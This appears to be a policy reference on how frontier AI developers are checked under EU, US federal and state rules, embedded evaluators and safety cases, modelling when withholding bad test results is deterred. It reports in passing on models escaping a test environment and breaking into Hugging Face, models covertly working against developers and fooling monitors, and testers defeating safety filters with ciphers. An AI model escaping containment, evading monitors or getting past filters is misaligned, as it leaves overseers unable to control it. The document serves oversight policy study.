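A developer can release a model before the review finishes, or even starts. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report on time and the full report up to 15 business days later. Customers may then be using the model before the AI Office has seen most of the evidence.

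One part of the Code does resemble committed scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. This duty applies however reassuring the developer's own results look. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator but find none. The developer also chooses the evaluator.

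The Commission's own checks are discretionary. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It may demand documents from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It may also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But it has no duty to evaluate a set share of models, so a developer whose report appears complete can hope that the Commission won't investigate further.

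Fines apply to breaches of the Act and to incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests. It is less clear whether they apply when a model report omits a bad result and nobody queries the report, because the Code is voluntary and departing from it does not automatically breach the Act. Large fines may also deter less than their size suggests, because a reviewer who can choose how much to check may check less when fines are large.

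Developers that don't sign still have to obey the Act. The Commission said in 2025 that it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code. It said other developers would have to explain how their own measures comply and could expect more requests for information. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

This is a form of lighter checking in return for a fuller submission. It works if following the Code is harder for a developer with something to hide than for others. Signing is easy for anyone, so the benefit depends on whether the AI Office looks at what signatories send.

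### Voluntary testing by the US government

The federal approach rests on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. It covers advanced cyber capabilities, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems. The process has three steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified benchmarks and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
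2. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model regardless of the test results. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer much less.

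If officials can run their own tests on a model instead of only reading the developer's file, the developer gains little by hiding results that those tests would reproduce. But this advantage applies only to cyber capabilities, and only if the developer later releases the same version that officials tested. A worrying result about biological weapons falls outside the order's benchmarks.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that it did not publish it. The available documents therefore don't settle whether the government has fixed the depth of its tests in advance. It may still have done so, because a promise to test to a fixed depth mainly has to convince developers, and the agencies could show them the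 plan in confidence. But nobody outside the arrangement could tell whether the agencies kept to the plan, so quietly doing less would do little damage to their reputation.

The secrecy also keeps outsiders from treating a refusal as a bad sign, because they don't know which developers offered their models for testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from AI developers, as independent assessors. Government agencies would keep the final decision. This would add a second opinion, but it would bind the reviewer only if the agencies also had to use the assessors for every model, or for a share of models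 they fixed in advance.

A civilian body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also evaluates AI models. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, adds that CAISSI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its assessments.

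If that is accurate, developers and the public have lost their main way to see how much the centre checks. The centre may still be testing as thoroughly as before, but a political office that can influence its work has more opportunity to shorten a test when a popular release is waiting, which is the temptation that committing to tests in advance is meant to remove.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes the agreement's four layers: each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the auditors' reports.

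The accord imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and sets no technical standard for what the auditor must test. A company could hire a demanding auditor with access to every test log, or one that only interviews a few managers, and claim in either case to have kept its word.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the White House announced dates for some of these steps after a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, and they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the same date.

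The dates make the accord easier to monitor, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord commits companies only to having a reviewer and doesn't specify how much reviewing must be done, so it is closer to the developer's pledge discussed at the start of this reference than to committed scrutiny.

Federal policy may change again soon. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October.

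### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), neither law requires an independent audit, and both rely on the state attorney general for enforcement. State officials can investigate if they suspect an omission, but no one has to check a report that looks complete. Scrutiny is therefore discretionary, and there may be none in years when nothing raises suspicion.

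Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

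Every year, such a developer has to hire a third party to audit its compliance with the law's main section. The auditor must have experience with the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer has to give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on site and take no copies.

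The Act fixes in advance how often audits happen, but not how thorough they must be. The developer cannot skip a year because its last report was clean, and a busy regulator cannot postpone the audit. For depth, the Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which are well established for company accounts but much less so for frontier models. An auditor could spend two weeks or six months on the work, and the developer chooses among auditors who may differ in how much time they spend. The audit provisions do not require a developer to change auditors after some years, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be agreeable.

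The developer also partly sets the standard it is audited against. The Act lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, but the developer writes the content and then has to comply with it. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a hundred tests before each release. Publication limits this problem somewhat, since critics can compare the frameworks of rival companies.

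The audit could uncover a withheld result. The section that the auditor examines also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A transparency report that left out the only alarming test result might break that rule. The auditor would have to compare the published summary with the underlying records to notice the omission, and the Act allows this comparison but does not explicitly require it.

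The auditor's report must describe the methods, the information reviewed, any material deviations from the law and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

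The description of methods matters even when an audit finds nothing wrong, because it shows developers and the public how hard the auditor looked. If the state asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact the protected material, so officials may have to take the auditor's word on the most sensitive points.

The Act also protects safety staff who report violations to the state and requires companies to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns, which could raise the chance that a withheld result comes to light. An employee who remembers a missing test may be more likely to expose a dishonest developer than an auditor who has never heard of it. Large developers also pay the state's costs of administering the law, which makes the budget for that work somewhat less vulnerable to cuts.

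Each audit will probably have more to cover in future. Only a handful of models now exceed the Act's computing threshold, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Act requires one audit per developer, not one per model. If auditors' budgets don't grow with the number of models, they will check each model less thoroughly, even though every company meets its annual duty.

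A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, which Illinois will accept if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. Those requirements must include independent third-party audits, so a purely voluntary arrangement would be unlikely to qualify.

California has taken a different route to outside verification with SB 813, which provides for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems. The governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the assessors. AB 1405, from the same session, provides for a registry of AI auditors, according to *California Closes Legislative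 Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

An earlier version of SB 813, which a California Assembly committee analysed, covered two kinds of audit. One verified that an AI system complied with state law, and the other assessed it against an advanced safety standard. The difference matters because a dangerous model can comply with a law that only requires its developer to publish documents.

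A developer can avoid SB 813's assessors without breaking any rule. But if most of its competitors obtained a respected certificate, customers might treat the lack of one as a bad sign, much as buyers in Grossman's model distrust a seller who offers no warranty. That would require assessors strict enough to make the certificate informative, and the state has not yet shown how strict they will be.

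### Review before release and audit afterwards

A review before release can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. A periodic audit covers a company's conduct over the past year, and may begin after the model has been in use for months. Under the Illinois Act, a developer has to publish its transparency report before or at release, but nobody has to verify the report by then. If releases are spread evenly over the year, the next audit begins on average six months after a release, when the company may already have replaced the model.

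The delay also leaves the fine as the only deterrent to withholding evidence. A developer caught after release has already earned much of what the release was worth, unlike the developer in the constructed example.

Suppose a developer with a bad result can either withhold it and release at once, or disclose it and lose 80% of the release's value to the delay. To deter withholding, the expected fine has to be at least that 80%. The table shows the most valuable release for which the largest possible fine is enough. The EU row assumes a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

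| Largest fine | If discovery is certain | If the chance of discovery is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation: $1 million | $1.25 million | $0.5 million |
| Illinois, later violation: $3 million | $3.75 million | $1.5 million |
| EU, 3% of turnover: €600 million | €750 million | €300 million |

For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, a major model is presumably worth far more than $4 million. On these assumptions, the Illinois fine alone would not deter withholding even if auditors always discovered it. The EU's fine could deter it for many releases if the chance of discovery were high enough.

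The calculation leaves out some costs that may be larger than the fine. A published audit report that exposed a hidden test could lose the company customers, and Cooley warns its clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and litigation. One release might also involve several violations. In the EU, the Commission could restrict or withdraw the model, reducing its remaining value.

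An annual audit can still improve later releases, since a company that expects an auditor to read its files has a reason to keep them in order. But the audit provisions require developers to keep the audit report and have no similar rule for raw test logs. If a company deletes the logs of a bad test before the auditor arrives, even a long audit may find no sign of it.

### Evaluators inside the company

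Most outside evaluators of frontier models have tested them remotely. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case had even less access, relying on published documents. Neither arrangement lets outsiders search a developer's records for missing results, but embedded assessments could. Onsite inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early embedded assessments. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks. He attacked part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that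 hosts AI models.

The OpenAI investigation also shows that on-site access doesn't guarantee a high probability of detection. The evaluators could not question the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both chief executives have since promised more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI then signed agreements with four organisations, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported:

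- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it discovers.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
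- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

The assessors will receive material such as source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, "based on what each evaluation needs". This is much more than a developer would put in a model report. It also weakens the developer's control over the evidence, because an assessor who can read staff discussions may learn of a test that the final report omits. But OpenAI selected the four organisations and agreed on the topics with them, so a result on another topic might go unseen.

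Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Evaluators should receive any further information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. Visits could also be periodic, unannounced or prompted by an incident. A single visit with a known end date is the weakest deterrent, since the developer can behave well until the evaluators leave.

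Continuous assessment is expensive if it means checking everything. In the constructed example, full coverage would be worth as much to the reviewer as the original 40% lottery only if the cost of each check fell from 0.5 to 0.2. Evaluators who already know a company's systems might make some of that saving. Unannounced visits would be closer to a lottery, although an evaluator free to choose when to visit could also decide not to visit at all.

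The value of an assessment also depends on who controls the report. Developers have legitimate secrets, and a careless report could teach outsiders how to evade a company's defences. Publication arrangements could range from silence about the review to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions.

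Suppose a developer can block half of all adverse findings, and readers cannot tell a report with a blocked finding from a clean one. Even a perfect check then reveals a problem to them only half the time, so deterrence takes twice as many checks. If the evaluator reports that the developer removed something important, readers can respond with suspicion, which gives the developer much less reason to block findings.

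Serious concerns would go first to the developer's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if those mechanisms failed. For now, these are mostly proposals. A company's promise to admit evaluators is only as binding as its contracts and reputation make it, and it does not require the evaluators to be thorough. Few of the terms that would determine how thorough they are have become standard.

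### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. The new model would not yet exist at that point, so the developer would have to rely on results from earlier or smaller models, forecasts of what the new one could do, and plans for monitoring it.

The change could make disclosure easier to secure. A developer that has finished training has a product ready to sell, and a bad result puts all of its value at risk. Before training, it still has to pay for the run, so permission to proceed is worth less. Suppose that training costs half of the 1 that a release is worth in the constructed example, and that a later start after repairs is still worth 0.2. The checking rate that deters a developer from withholding a bad result from a smaller model is then:

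(0.5 − 0.2) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.2

This is half the original rate. A safety case written before training could also list the tests the developer intends to run, so a reviewer with a dated copy would notice a missing result.

Neither benefit is automatic. If only the developer reads the early safety case, nobody outside can compare it with the final one. Forecasts about an untrained model may be badly wrong, so the reviewer would need to look again before release. And even if a developer says when it should argue for safety, that doesn't settle whether anyone else will examine the argument, how closely, or what happens if they find it unconvincing.

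### What developers leave out

Nobody knows how many bad results AI developers withhold, because a successfully withheld result leaves no public trace. The available evidence covers what the rules let developers leave out and what outsiders have found when they gained access.

One important omission is the result of testing a model before safeguards are applied. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 60% of dangerous questions before filters are added and to 1% afterwards. Both figures are true, but the first shows what could happen if someone disabled the filters or stole the model. Some outside evaluators have already tested versions with the usual refusals removed. The EU Code requires signatories to give a suitable number of outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

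The Illinois Act requires a developer to summarise its risk assessments and their results, but doesn't specify whether safeguards should be on or off during those assessments. A developer could therefore publish the 1% and leave out the 60%. An auditor might judge that misleading, though the Act doesn't settle whether it is.

Reports can also leave out how a company uses its own models. Developers increasingly use their most capable systems to write code and do AI research, sometimes before the public has access to them. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and under the EU Code, developers describe how a model has been used in developing other models, but neither specifies which facts the developer has to give (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

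One proposal is a list of questions that would at least let a reviewer see which answers are missing. For example, a developer would report how long its internal models usually work without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Sensitive details could go to regulators or trusted third parties, while the public would get a summary.

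Companies do volunteer some of this information. Anthropic has disclosed that staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from one internal model, and OpenAI has described how its researchers used a model to monitor a training run. These examples are mostly favourable or neutral for the companies, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would be equally open about a monitor that failed.

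When outsiders gain access, they often find problems. Government testers in the United States and Britain received non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use and found ways to defeat them, including disguising requests in a cipher. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The vulnerabilities METR found at Anthropic are a similar case. The developers apparently did not know about these problems either, so the findings are evidence that self-testing misses things, not that developers hid what they knew.

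A lawsuit may provide more direct evidence. According to ITPro, California has sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Other admissions of misbehaving models followed the news of that attack, which suggests that publicity prompted at least some disclosures that the existing rules had not. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI may have reported some of the 80 incidents at the time, so the figure is not a count of withheld results.
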